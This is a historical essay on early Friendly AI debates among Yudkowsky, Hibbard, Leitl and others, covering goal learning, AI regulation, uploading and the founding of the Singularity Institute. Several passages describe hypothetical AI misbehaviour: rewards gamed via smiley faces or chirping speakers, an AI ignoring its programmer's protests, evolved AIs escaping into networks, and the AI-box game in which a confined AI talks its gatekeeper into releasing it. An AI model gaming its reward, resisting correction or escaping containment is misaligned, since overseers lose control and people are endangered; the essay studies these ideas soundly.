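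Asking the programmer to confirm an instruction catches typing errors, but a programmer who sincerely believes something false will confirm it. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the AI to examine what had caused the instruction. If someone means to type "friendly" and types "frqendly", the q did not come from anything he intended, so the AI should correct it. Yudkowsky hoped the AI could treat prejudices similarly. Suppose a programmer tells it to give half weight to the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P. His moral beliefs also rest on more general principles, such as that people count equally and that an exception needs a reason. An AI that had learned these principles could see that the instruction conflicts with them. It would try to do what the programmer would have told it to do if he had made no errors of fact or reasoning.

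The AI also has to check before it acts. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI decides to turn the universe into copies of him. If it treats its goal as correct by definition, it ignores his protests. If its goal is his satisfaction, it offers to rewire his brain to make him satisfied. If it looks for the intention behind his words, it accepts the correction, but only after it has converted the Midwest. The last version asks him first, because a ten-second delay does very little harm compared with a mistake of that size.

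Nobody had yet written the program that this plan described. Yudkowsky warned that unless programmers define such a system very carefully, its supposed goals will become stand-ins for whatever events can adjust them, in this case keystrokes. He also hoped that an AI able to correct its makers' errors would arrive at the same goals whoever built it, and so be "not a Friendly AI, but the Friendly AI". This would happen only if people's moral principles mostly agree once the mistakes are removed, which he gave reasons to hope for but did not prove.

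### Friendly with a capital F

In April 2002 Lee Corbin, a subscriber to the lists, suggested that an AI would do people a favour by uploading them all. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Definitions of friendliness?*, answered that uploading people without their consent, instead of exterminating them, would be friendly but not Friendly. He thought the same of an AI that took 99 per cent of the universe for itself and looked after humans in the rest. He used "friendly" for ordinary kindness and "Friendly" as a technical term, and an AI could be kind in many ways without being Friendly. In 1999 he had been willing to give up his own share to the Powers, but now he thought a Friendly AI would not make such a division.

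Eugen Leitl took the disagreement as proof that people had no common measure of Friendliness. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed they did. He said he only needed to get the structure right, meaning the machinery for learning and correcting goals, and the AI would have to work out the content. This reply relies on the convergence he had hoped for in 2001. His own examples also included content, since somebody who cared only about people's welfare might not object to uploading them without asking.

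The AI was still meant to learn what was right mainly from its programmers, but by October 2003 Yudkowsky was thinking about humanity as a whole. *Friendly AI Critical Failure Table* (Yudkowsky, 2003), a joke for players of role-playing games, lists what might happen to a project that got something wrong. One AI treats people as they expect it to rather than as they want it to. Another obeys any majority vote of the United Nations General Assembly, and a third picks a ruler of the world by a fair lottery among all six billion people. A fourth abandons "humane morality" and extrapolates a new one from bonobos, which implies that a successful AI would have extrapolated its morality from humans.

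Yudkowsky turned this into a definition in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The AI's objective is "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be and had grown up further together, as quoted in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). The AI would have to predict what people would want under those conditions and act where their wishes agree.

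The change made the programmers much less important. In the 2001 design, the AI would start from the programmers' values and correct their mistakes. By 2004 the programmers were to direct it to humanity's values instead, so a bad team could in principle get the same result as a good one. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story about religious fundamentalists who are about to finish the first superintelligence when they consider that an atheist might have built it instead. Both sides eventually agree not to impose their morality on each other.

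The story depends on people's wishes agreeing, and it assumes that they would. In 2001 Yudkowsky had needed convergence among possible programmers, and now he needed it among billions of people. If their wishes still conflicted after the extrapolation, the AI would learn little from the definition about the conflicts that matter most. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* also rejects the underlying idea that humanity has a hidden goal for an AI to discover and pursue.

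### Hibbard's alternative

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Madison, thought Yudkowsky was wrong to start with a goal stated in words. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) argued that words mean nothing to a machine until it has learned to connect them with experience, and that learning needs a reward. An AI whose only goal was a statement about Friendliness would have no reward until it understood the statement. Hibbard wanted a goal that a machine could measure from the beginning, and chose human happiness.

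Hibbard had published the proposal in a computing journal in 2001. Engineers would first build simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values, so that human happiness rewarded the machines and unhappiness punished them. The machines would also learn to predict how happy people would be in future. He described the emotion he wanted to give them as unconditional love for all humans.

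In 2006 Yudkowsky was about to use this proposal in a book chapter as an example of a fatal mistake. In his draft, he asked whether such an AI would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard protested, and the two argued about it on several mailing lists. Hibbard said that any superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, agreed that it could, but thought this was irrelevant. He cited a well-known and possibly apocryphal story about an army neural network meant to detect camouflaged tanks, which had instead learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. A network the size of a galaxy, he said, would have done the same with those photographs. In a later message he explained why. Suppose an AI learns from examples in which human smiles are good, and dogs, cats, boats and cars are not, and only afterwards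 encounters smiley faces. The rules "human smiles are good" and "anything shaped like a smile is good" fit the examples equally well. More intelligence will help the AI notice the difference between a person and a picture, but it won't determine which rule the AI has learned to value. By the time the AI can make smiley faces in vast numbers, it is too late to correct it by showing disapproval.

In *Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) replied that the scenario was inconsistent, because it required a machine clever enough to rule the world but too stupid to recognise a human being. He also said that reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape behaviour, was a general type of problem and not a particular program, so Yudkowsky could not refute it by pointing to the failures of simple neural networks. He argued that people agree about what is human, and that an AI rewarded for agreeing with them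 would classify things as they do.

By then Hibbard had already dropped the hard-wiring. In a 2004 version, the AI would keep learning what people and happiness are, and be rewarded for agreeing with the people it currently recognised. As further safeguards, the AI would count the dead as maximally unhappy, so it would gain nothing by killing miserable people, and would average happiness over the population, so it would have no reason to change the number of people. It would also give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky called this rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

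Yudkowsky's objection also applies to Hibbard's revised proposal, although Hibbard was right that one vivid example does not prove that every such system must fail. Yudkowsky asked what would stop the AI from building tiny speakers that chirped "Yes! Good job!" and counting those as agreement. An AI might know that people would reject the speakers and still find them rewarding, much as a person can know that sweetener isn't sugar and enjoy it anyway. Hibbard's answer shows how an AI could learn what people mean, but the AI would also have to care about that more than about the signal. Yudkowsky's own 2001 design ran the same risk, as he had acknowledged when he warned about stand-ins.

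### Should governments regulate AI?

Yudkowsky complained that Hibbard treated Friendly AI as a fairly easy problem in theory and thought the main difficulty was political. In May 2003 Hibbard had made a detailed case for regulating AI, a policy that Yudkowsky in 2001 had listed among those he opposed. Hibbard thought a ban would fail because people would want the benefits of AI, and enforcing it would mean halting technology worldwide. He thought leaving AI unregulated, which he described as the policy of the Singularity Institute and most SL4 subscribers, would almost certainly end in an unsafe AI. Rich institutions would have motives to build one, and even well-meaning institutions might cut corners.

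Hibbard did not want regulation yet, because he thought that machines with real intelligence were decades away and that rules would do more harm than good until a project achieved a breakthrough. After that, designers would have to satisfy inspectors that their systems were safe, as with other dangerous technologies. Critics said that this would let whoever ignored the rules win. Hibbard replied that outlaws would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government could fund a safe project on the scale of its defence budget, then about $400 billion a year. He admitted that countries without regulation were a "disturbing problem", and could only hope that the world would be more cooperative by the time rules were needed.

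Ben Goertzel had pointed out that safeguards like Hibbard's suit a gradual takeoff, and Hibbard accepted that regulation would come too late if intelligence rose faster than the public could react. But he expected years or decades between the first intelligent machines and the Singularity. He also expected people to lose the ability to understand new designs, after which safe AIs would check one another. This checking would do little good unless the first of those AIs was safe, so Hibbard's policy still depended on solving the technical problem.

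### What Yudkowsky gave up, and what he remembered

During the 2006 exchange Yudkowsky also disowned *Creating Friendly AI*. He called it a legitimate example of what not to do and said that he had moved on to "different approaches and higher standards". Hibbard doubted that he had repudiated all of it. In the reply that Hibbard quotes, Yudkowsky said he could not think of any positive proposal in it that he would call correct, except perhaps a section that re-derived a standard result about the value of information. The proposals he no longer considered correct therefore included the single supergoal, the external reference and the methods for correcting programmers. He still stood by some of his criticisms of other people's methods.

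Yudkowsky admitted to a general error rather than rejecting the proposals one at a time. He told Hibbard that for some years he too had judged how stupid a mind was by how far its choices were from what he himself was looking for. In 2001 he had discussed a sceptic who imagines an AI turning the solar system into a computer to solve a mathematical problem. He had replied that everyone in the audience knows this is unfriendly, and that an AI which fully understood human judgement might need no compromises in its design. Hibbard said something similar about smiley faces. Yudkowsky's standard of proof had also risen. In 2001 he wanted an AI that could survive "ludicrous amounts of programmer error", but by 2006, according to Hibbard, he wanted to prove that a design would never violate certain conditions.

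Yudkowsky told the story again in a series of blog posts in September 2008. In one of them, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Read the Sequences), which GreaterWrong (2008) dates to 19 September, he blamed "a mysterious view of morality" held by his younger self, whom he called "Eliezer1997". This account agrees with what he had written in 2001 about relying on an objective morality.

The dates are less consistent. Yudkowsky and Ruby's index to the posts, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, places the change between about 2000 and 2003, with the last and most painful step in 2003. But readers commenting on Yudkowsky's *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) quoted him as dating a decisive realisation to late 2002 and saying he had failed to update for the previous six years. His stated beliefs had changed a great deal in those six years, which began around the time of *Staring into the Singularity*.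 In 1999 he was no longer certain that superintelligence would be good, and by June 2001 he no longer relied on an objective morality. His statement about failing to update makes more sense if it refers to his plans, since he went on to say that he had to change what he was doing, stop, and admit that he did not yet know how to build the AI.

Shane Legg, an AI researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, objected in the comments on the 2008 post that anyone who solved Friendliness before designing an AI would miss important problems and finish after somebody else. Yudkowsky answered that the two were the same task, because doing the right thing "is not a module, it is the AI". If Yudkowsky was right, a rival would gain little from a head start, because its AI would not be safe. But Legg's warning about timing would still hold, because an unsafe AI could arrive first.

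Another reader compared the post with a message Yudkowsky wrote on 9 December 2002. In it, Yudkowsky said he would like to see organisations work on enhancing human intelligence, and offered them his ideas if somebody would spend at least $100 million a year and resolve the legal problems with the American drug regulator. He expected nobody to do so while computers kept improving, and said this was why his institute worked on AI. The reader could not tell whether the message came before or after the realisation. Either way, Yudkowsky still preferred AI to enhanced humans for the kind of reason he had given den Otter in 1999, that AI would probably arrive first.

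## Should AI research have been held back until people could upload?

Eugen Leitl agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would probably arrive before uploading, but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought the first AI to take off would very probably kill everyone, so people should slow AI research and speed up uploading. They argued about this on the Extropians list from September 2000 to June 2002. Den Otter had wanted to delay AI so that he and his partners could become Powers first. Leitl doubted anyone then on the list would be among the first uploads, and wanted millions of people to upload after them.

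### How Leitl expected AI to arrive

Leitl did not believe that programmers could write a mind by hand. He expected somebody to breed one with an evolutionary algorithm, a program that produces many variants of a candidate, tests them, keeps the best and varies those again. This can work without anybody understanding the result. Leitl pointed to experiments on chips that software can rewire, in which evolutionary algorithms had found compact and surprising circuits that people could neither analyse nor improve by hand. A mind bred this way would not contain a neat list of goals for its makers to edit. When the subscriber J. R. Molloy asked in September 2000 how to make sure that AIs stayed friendly, Leitl answered that he knew of no method, and that the only thing that might work was not to evolve any AIs until there were uploads able to cope with them.

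Leitl gave his reasoning most fully in May 2001, in the thread "Keeping AI at bay", after Damien Broderick asked him what it would mean to be "ready" for AI. He noted that hardware was improving much faster than programmers' ability to use it. He expected the gap to grow as molecular electronics arrived and fast optical networks connected the world's computers, all of them running bloated, buggy code. Somebody might then find an evolutionary method that used the hardware far better, breed the core of an AI with it, and release the AI into the network on purpose or by accident. The AI would find enormous spare capacity there. People would soon lose control, and not long afterwards they might die as a side effect of whatever the AI and its descendants were doing. Leitl called this outcome a Blight, after the malevolent Power in one of Vinge's novels.

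Uploading looked much harder to Leitl, because the brain has no clean design that an engineer could extract. The first uploads would have to simulate nerve cells at a low level, which would make them slow and power-hungry. An AI that had evolved on the same hardware would use it many orders of magnitude more efficiently. Better ways of encoding a human mind were possible, but nobody knew how to find them. Until somebody did, people would remain slow thinkers who depended on a fragile environment on a single planet. Leitl called this period the window of vulnerability. In June 2002 he concluded that people should respond to it by reducing the rate of the most dangerous experiments and pushing for technologies that made them less vulnerable.

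Anders Sandberg noticed that the argument needed software to improve in one sudden jump. He agreed that software lagged behind hardware, but saw no reason why the gap had to last until the jump. If progress in chips slowed for a while, for example, firms would have a strong incentive to write better programs for the chips they had. Leitl replied that the gap had lasted four or five decades and that programmers were too attached to their tools to close it. He also proposed a mechanism for the jump. In an ordinary evolutionary algorithm, the researcher fixes the rule for producing variants. If the rule could evolve too, it would get better at producing useful variants, including variants of itself. This is much the same loop as in Yudkowsky's seed AI, except that the program doesn't need to understand its own design.

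Sandberg had some experience of evolving such rules and had found it very hard. He thought that a good rule for one problem would probably not suit another, and that complex, ill-defined problems might have no good rule at all. He had also seen no evidence that computing power would produce intelligence without the right algorithms. Leitl conceded much of this the next day, admitting that raw computing power would achieve nothing from the wrong starting point and that getting past the first barrier might take several decades of hard work. The sudden jump was still possible after these concessions, but it depended on an algorithm that nobody had.

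Damien Sullivan doubted that an evolved AI would take off even if somebody produced one, because its code would be a cryptic mess, nearly as hard to redesign as a brain. Leitl answered that it would be a mess "hacking itself, and the hardware it runs on", and that there would be a large population of such AIs. A population can keep evolving without understanding itself, so Sullivan had not ruled out further progress. But that progress would come by trial and error, and its speed would depend on the same unproven improvement in the rule for producing variants.

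Yudkowsky objected to Leitl's prediction, made in September 2000, that the first AI in the network would fill it with mutated copies of itself, which would then compete for computers. He asked what goal could lead an AI to do this, since splitting into rival species would serve neither friendliness nor its own survival. Leitl replied that the AI didn't need such a goal, because selection follows wherever things copy themselves imperfectly and resources are limited. He was right about that, but an AI could protect its goals by checking its copies for errors or making very few copies. Leitl thought it ridiculous to suppose that any mind could prevent evolution for ever, both within itself and among distant copies. Neither man had more than an analogy to go on. The disagreement mattered because, if Leitl was right, choosing the first AI's goals would have little effect on what later AIs did.

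### Uploads as protectors

Samantha Atkins, another subscriber, suggested a compromise in the September 2000 thread "Why would AI want to be friendly?": improving people gradually with implants. Leitl thought this would work in principle if no evolved AI appeared in the meantime, but he expected it to take too long. Brain surgery is risky, and joining nerve cells to digital electronics requires a very good understanding of the cells. The biological parts would also keep such a person slow.

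An ordinary upload would not be fast enough either. Leitl distinguished an immature upload, which is a detailed simulation of a person's nerve cells and still very human, from a mature one, which has edited itself extensively and runs in a more efficient form, a thousand to a million times faster than a biological person. His practical test of maturity was whether a population of such uploads could survive alongside evolved AIs. As a first step he wanted a large project to simulate the nematode worm, which he thought would take ten to fifteen years if it started at once. Simulations of the fruit fly, the mouse and eventually the human being would follow. Molloy correctly objected that uploads were purely hypothetical, but the AIs were hypothetical too.

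Leitl himself saw a serious problem with the plan. By the time uploads were mature enough to protect anyone, they would have changed so much that people could not count on them to do it. People who had not uploaded would depend on the uploads' kindness, both for protection from the AIs and for not being killed by the uploads themselves. In 2001 he expected uploads to eventually become indistinguishable from AIs, and he warned that the leading uploads might refuse to wait for the rest, "in which case we're dead meat, too". Vinge had raised a similar worry about amplified humans in 1993. Uploading would therefore mainly help the people who did it, which is why Leitl wanted so many to do it before anyone lifted the restrictions.

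### Firewalls, rules and lists of researchers

In March 2002 a subscriber named Colin Hales asked Leitl what needed doing. Leitl wanted researchers to run evolutionary AI experiments only on machines with no connection to any network, under written containment procedures, and to wipe every component before using it elsewhere. Nobody was to make an AI smarter than a chimpanzee or a dog until people were ready. Somebody would keep track of AI researchers, of sales of computer clusters and of what the buyers did with them. Governments or other funders would pay for research on scanning and simulating brains, and for a foothold in space. The first few uploads would act as regulators while as many other people as possible uploaded, and then the restrictions would end. Leitl said he did not like half of the plan.

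Much of the list concerned computer security. If an AI needs a certain amount of computing power to get started, and the world's computers are hard to break into, it can't steal that power. Leitl wanted provably secure network protocols, cash rewards for people who broke them, and hardware that could isolate or shut down parts of the network. He also suggested releasing a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to search for weaknesses and force people to repair them. Atkins asked what would stop the worm from becoming intelligent. Leitl said that it would have no machinery for thinking and would serve as an immune system. That is a fair answer about a simple worm, but Leitl also wanted a large research programme on mutating machine code, the kind of research he expected to produce the AI itself.

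Atkins thought freedom was more important than tracking anybody who seemed a little frightening, and she predicted that progress would stop if researchers needed permission for everything new. Leitl compared his rules with those for recombinant DNA research, in which biologists combine genes from different organisms. Governments regulated this research, severely when it involved dangerous human pathogens, yet it still progressed. He admitted that such rules would be unprecedented in computer science.

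Rafal Smigrodzki pressed Leitl harder in June. Smigrodzki (2002), in *Fluffy bunnies and the FAI*, found uploading far more appealing than Yudkowsky's plan but feared that Yudkowsky was right. He asked how many policemen and soldiers, and what kind of laws, it would take to halt the research for long enough. Leitl said he had no time for a proper analysis but named two main measures: making vendors liable for insecure systems and breaking up the existing software monopolies. He also proposed monitoring and partitioning the network; tracking published research, hardware purchases and competent AI researchers; and strictly containing dangerous work. He wrote that none of this guaranteed anything, but that it would reduce the risk with tolerable side effects.

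Smigrodzki argued against each of the measures. Breaking up monopolies would encourage invention, which Leitl wanted to slow. Securing the network would hardly delay researchers who developed an AI on their own machines, as most said they intended to. Tracking people and purchases would be far more demanding than controlling cryptography exports, which had failed. He expected a desktop computer to match the brain's hardware by 2020, when even a small group of fanatics might be able to assemble an AI from downloaded modules. By then a ban would require surveillance of every computer and programmer in the world, and either political union with China and Russia or a nuclear war against them. Otherwise military laboratories would build the AI first. He asked whether Leitl was willing to accept those consequences.

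Leitl called the claim about fanatics remarkably silly. He argued that breeding an AI would mean repeating part of what evolution had done across a whole planet over a billion years, and that the early stages would need an absurd amount of hardware. A facility that size would be harder to hide than an indoor cannabis farm. Regulators could also watch for several leading researchers suddenly disappearing from public view, and he would have watched people working on artificial life and brain-like chips most closely.

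This answer explains how the items on the list fit together. Secure networks would prevent an AI project from using other people's computers, so it would have to buy its own, which regulators would notice. Later proposals to regulate AI through its hardware also assume that dangerous systems need conspicuous amounts of computing. The approach therefore depended on the first AI being expensive. Yudkowsky had written in September 2000 that he expected a seed AI project to be comparatively cheap, and if he was right, inspectors would have had very little to find.

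In reply to Smigrodzki's point about military laboratories, Leitl said that he had no idea whether they could produce a human-level AI, and that defence work tended to be conservative. This did not answer the point, because the governments he was relying on to inspect everybody else's computers were also the organisations best able to run a large project in secret. Bill Hibbard's fuller case for regulation, a year later, had the same problem.

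### Would restraint have reduced the danger?

When the argument resumed in April 2001, Leitl wrote that a non-negligible probability of disaster was enough to make AI a terrible idea. He sided with Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had called for people to give up certain lines of research, though Leitl only wanted them to "hold the horses until we're ready".

Yudkowsky answered that people could not avoid existential risks altogether and had to compare them. He thought that someone who could not tolerate any such risk would choose badly. This person would reject a plan with a 20 per cent risk in favour of one with a 1 per cent chance of removing all risk and a 99 per cent chance of leaving a 60 per cent risk. The second plan's overall risk is 59.4 per cent (0.99 × 60), nearly three times that of the first.

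The arithmetic is correct, but Yudkowsky picked the numbers. Let $a$ be the risk if a careful AI project goes ahead, $f$ the risk if people try restraint and fail, and $p$ the chance that restraint works and removes the danger. Restraint is then the safer choice when

$$(1-p)\,f < a, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1 - \frac{a}{f}.$$

With $f$ at Yudkowsky's 60 per cent, the required chance of success changes a great deal with the risk from the careful project.

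| Risk if the careful project goes ahead | Chance of success that restraint needs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 67% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 55% | 8% |
| 60% | any chance at all |

Leitl belonged near the bottom of the table. He thought that almost any AI able to improve itself would end in a Blight, whatever its makers intended. He therefore considered a careful project hardly safer than a careless one, and thought even a feeble attempt at restraint was worth making. To change his mind, Yudkowsky had to show either that careful design made AI much safer or that failed restraint would leave the world worse off than no restraint.

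In June 2002 Yudkowsky argued that attempts to slow research down would slow universities and non-profit groups before companies, companies before the military, and liberal democracies before rogue states. The people most likely to obey a rule are the ones who already worry about safety. Lee Corbin wanted AI groups to build in some kindness towards people, but feared that a race would be won by those who left it out. A ban that stopped only the scrupulous would make that more likely.

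Leitl had a partial answer. He told Atkins that he was not aiming at absolute security, only at fewer places where a runaway AI could start. Leitl later compared the process to nucleation, the way crystals begin to grow at scattered points in a liquid. On this view a leaky ban still helps. Suppose that 100 laboratories each have a 1 per cent chance of starting a runaway AI. The chance that at least one of them does so is

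$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If rules closed 80 of the laboratories, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. But if the remaining 20 were the secretive and careless ones, each with a 5 per cent chance, the total would be 64 per cent and the ban would have achieved nothing. These figures are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement. Leitl focused on the number of experiments, while Yudkowsky was concerned with who would still be running them. Yudkowsky also thought that one of the careful laboratories might build a Friendly AI and end the danger for good, so closing those laboratories would mean losing that chance.

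Michael Roy Ames (2002) thought the idea impractical because millions of computers could run such experiments. He added that people become less vulnerable by gaining power, that better tools and better organisation now required more intelligence, and that giving up AI would leave it to "the bad guys". He equated relinquishment with suicide and said he would not stop trying. The number of computers is a problem only if an ordinary computer is enough for a dangerous experiment, which Leitl denied. Ames's objection to giving up AI carries less weight than he gave it, because Leitl did not want to abolish AI. Leitl considered systems at the level of an insect or a small mammal safe, and thought that automated factories and space exploration needed them.

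When told that somebody somewhere would build an AI anyway, Leitl replied that this treated the probability as 100 per cent and assumed that nobody could intervene. That is a good reply to fatalism, but the belief in a sudden takeoff, which made restraint seem urgent to him, also gives every competitor a reason to cheat. Sandberg observed in August 2003 that if strong self-improvement is possible, AI development becomes "first come, first win" and encourages arms races. Leitl never explained how governments that believed this would agree to hold back.

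### Was there time to upload?

Yudkowsky thought it absurd to expect uploading before AI. He repeated the argument he had used against den Otter, that computers able to run large numbers of uploads would already have produced an AI. On 8 June 2002 he asked how uploading, which required enormous advances in computing and neuroscience, could possibly come before a seed AI. Leitl answered that it would if people advanced the alternatives and prevented anyone from building a seed AI.

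The reply is better than it sounds, because Leitl had never claimed that uploading would come first without help. He had said himself in 2001 that an upload would need far more computing power than an AI. He saw AI arriving first as the problem to be solved, so Yudkowsky did not refute him by repeating that it would. The objection does show how hard the ban would be to maintain, because computers would have to keep improving until they could run millions of uploads, and every improvement would make an illegal AI cheaper.

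Leitl came close to making a distinction that could have resolved this difficulty. Running a finished AI may take much less computing power than running an upload, but finding that AI by evolution may take much more. The first computers able to run an upload would then be too weak to evolve an AI, so uploads might come first. But this fits badly with his initial suspicion, in 2001, that AI was easier than uploading. He needed AI to be easy enough to threaten everybody but hard enough that inspectors could catch attempts to build it. AI might have fallen within that range, but he gave no estimate showing that it did.

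His estimates of the timing are hard to reconcile. In March 2002 he wrote that the window of high vulnerability was "starting soon". Three months later he told Smigrodzki that he did not expect human-level AI for decades, and that the necessary hardware would arrive in 2040 at the earliest, a date he admitted was meaningless. If he was right in June, people had time to develop uploading but little reason to start tracking researchers in 2002.

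Hal Finney had questioned the urgency a few days earlier. He complained that Yudkowsky and Leitl both assumed significant progress towards AI in the near future, when there was little evidence that anybody was on the right path. He cited Lenat's Cyc project, whose failure was then in the news, and noted that as far as he knew no mainstream AI researcher had endorsed Yudkowsky's plan. He added that nanotechnology, biotechnology and brain enhancement might pose more severe problems long before AI did. Yudkowsky could fairly have replied that he too thought Cyc a failure and was planning something different. But Finney's objection still weakened Yudkowsky's case more than Leitl's, because Yudkowsky justified building a Friendly AI as the nearest means of bringing a benevolent superhuman mind into the world, and if it was forty years away, another means might be nearer.

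Yudkowsky pressed most persistently for a concrete scenario. Leitl had given him one in a private online chat. A small group of uploads would refrain from making themselves more intelligent, scan a few million people, scatter them over the solar system in suspension, and only then let everyone improve without limit. When Yudkowsky brought this up on the list, Leitl called it an improvised idea, too idiotic for general discussion. The next day Leitl wrote that he had no specific scenario, and that how to enforce a ban was a separate issue that people would deal with in due time. Yudkowsky replied that enforcement was "the crux of the entire issue".

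Yudkowsky was right about enforcement, but he exaggerated in saying that Leitl had offered nothing. The March list gives a sequence of steps, a rough idea of who would carry them out, and a condition for ending the restrictions, which Leitl put at between a million and a billion uploads, preferably away from the Earth. It leaves out how countries would agree to any of this and how long it would take. Yudkowsky also asked for more than he could provide. He had published a long description of a Friendly AI, but nobody knew how to build one, and by 2006 he had disowned most of what he had written. Leitl was in a poor position to point this out, since he called the document unreadable and admitted he did not know the details of the design.

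### Who may set rules for everyone?

Leitl also had an objection that would stand even if Yudkowsky's AI worked exactly as Yudkowsky hoped. In a message that Yudkowsky answered on 8 June, Leitl warned of trouble as soon as "a very small group" wrote its idea of the current consensus into a seed AI and had a "despot proxy" enforce it. The subject came up because subscribers were arguing about whether anybody may define friendliness for other people.

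Yudkowsky called the description a gross misrepresentation. He agreed that any personal influence over humanity's whole future was undue, and said that Friendly AI was meant to prevent it. As in his 2001 design, the AI would learn the reasoning behind its programmers' opinions and discard whatever was peculiar to the programmers. If Leitl was saner than Yudkowsky, the AI ought to listen to Leitl, whoever had built it. Yudkowsky added that a democratic vote was no safeguard, since even two-thirds of all the thinking beings on Earth could make a moral mistake.

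This answers the charge that Yudkowsky intended to impose his own tastes. He might still have done so by accident, because the programmers would decide what counted as a moral process and what counted as a personal quirk. Leitl also pointed out that making a seed AI at all would greatly and irreversibly influence the future. He did not trust Yudkowsky, or anybody else "who goes on two legs", to do it.

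Leitl said he objected mainly to how the rules were enforced, whatever they were. He was thinking of Yudkowsky's "Sysop Scenario", a larger version of the system operator Yudkowsky had offered den Otter, in which a superintelligence controls the physical hardware on which everybody lives and does not carry out certain actions. Somebody who pointed a gun at an unwilling victim would get the equivalent of a computer's error message. Yudkowsky said the scenario rested on two assumptions, that a mind could gain such control and that using it would be right. Leitl rejected the second because he held that absolute control is intrinsically evil, however good the controller. When people enforce a consensus on one another, none of them is omnipotent, and the consensus can change. He feared that a fixed consensus would lead to stagnation.

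Yudkowsky asked whether the laws of physics were evil as well. He saw no moral difference between blocking a violent act and deterring it with the threat of life in prison, except that the threat causes more fear and pain. Societies already outlaw slavery, and he wondered why it would be worse to make it physically impossible. But he thought an AI that adjusted people's plans before they could act on them would be "entirely evil".

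The slavery example is strong, but it also helps Leitl. In the 1850s American law required people to help return escaped slaves to their owners, and many broke it because they thought it wicked. An operator that enforced the law of that time perfectly would have made that impossible. The laws of physics are different because nobody chose them and nobody could have chosen better ones. Yudkowsky would reply that a Friendly AI learns how moral views improve, so it would not freeze the views of any period. But then only the AI's own moral reasoning could correct a bad rule, and if the programmers had got that reasoning wrong, nobody outside would have the power to object. Yudkowsky told Leitl that if his argument was sound, a Friendly AI would presumably read it one day and agree, which assumes that the AI had turned out well.

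Yudkowsky also insisted that the Sysop Scenario was speculation, logically separate from Friendly AI, and regretted raising it. A Friendly mind might be weaker than its neighbours or equal to them, but he said that a seed AI must be able to serve, if necessary, as a singleton, a single power with no rivals. He also said that minds of human intelligence should not decide whether it became one. So the programmers would have to build something fit to hold absolute power and then let it choose. Leitl replied that building the AI that decides is itself a decision. Yudkowsky did not think that building it gave him undue influence. He also argued that people might have more choices under a Friendly singleton than in a world of many Powers, where everyone might need very harsh rules to protect themselves from each other.

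Leitl's own plan fares badly by the standard he applied to Yudkowsky. He wanted a small group of uploads to act as regulators while nobody else could resist them. In June 2002 he asked Yudkowsky to stop saying that he would "forcibly upload" people, but he had proposed it on the list himself. In September 2000 he wrote that people should have a choice, but that he would forcibly upload those who refused, erase their memory of it and let them believe that their old lives were continuing. He called this "ethically iffy". In May 2001 he asked whether to upload such people first and then give them a day or two to decide whether they wanted to go on living. By 2002 he seemed to prefer leaving them where they were, and accepted that many would probably die. He could still say that a Sysop would never have to give up its special position, whereas his regulators would give up theirs once enough people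 had joined them, but he had no way to make them do so.

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed basing the AI's goals on humanity's values instead of its programmers', which partly answered the objection about small groups. His change did not address Leitl's complaint about enforcement, because a single AI might still carry out humanity's wishes with nobody able to stop it, and its programmers would still decide when to switch it on.

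## What were the first organisations, and what did each set out to do?

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Atlanta in July 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, to build a kind of AI that Leitl wanted to prevent. Leitl began arguing with him that September. Bostrom was just as interested in superintelligence but had no plans to build one. His academic career took him to Oxford, where he opened the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005.

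### From a mailing list to a charity

Yudkowsky gathered supporters before he had an organisation. In the spring of 1999 he started a list for "Singularitarians", people who wanted to bring the Singularity about. Under its charter, set out in *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999), members would pool their time, brains, influence and money. That September, in *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he asked the extropians how their own institute had begun, who had paid for it at first and when it had become a charity. He asked the same about the Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that Drexler had helped to found to prepare for nanotechnology. Yudkowsky told readers not to take the question as a promise, but four months later he proposed an institution of his own in *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999).

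Yudkowsky started the SL4 list in February 2000. The name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale on which he ranked ideas about the future by how much they startle people. He moderated the list and, in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST* (Yudkowsky, 2002), described it as a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one. Subscribers were meant to discuss advanced questions without going over the basics again. This saved time, but people who doubted the basics had more room to say so on the Extropians list.

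Yudkowsky also tested Vinge's claim that a confined superhuman mind would talk its way out. He played an AI that could communicate only by text, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists three of these games between March 2002 and August 2005, and the gatekeeper let the AI out in all three. Yudkowsky later said that he had lost two others. He kept the conversations private, so nobody else could learn how he had won. His wins still counted against relying on a human guard, because he had only ordinary human intelligence.

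Brian Atkins was an internet entrepreneur whom Yudkowsky knew from the Extropians list. In May 2000 Yudkowsky rushed out a new version of *Coding a Transhuman AI* for a gathering of Foresight's supporters, and two months later he founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided its first money. Accounts differ on the day. *Yudkowsky* (2005), a copy of the Wikipedia article of that time, gives 22 July and lists only Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins as founders. Timelines gives 27 July and includes Sabine Atkins. The later date is somewhat more credible because the Timelines entry cites the institute's tax returns, though perhaps only as a source for the institute's purpose.

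Having an institute changed Yudkowsky's plans. His earlier proposal had involved starting a whole AI industry, but by September 2000 he had marked large parts of it obsolete. In a note added after the founding, he also wrote that the institute did not currently plan to develop its AI as open source. He had relied on open source as a safeguard in his argument with den Otter, and the institute was now asking people to trust its programmers much more than he had originally suggested.

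### Speed or safety?

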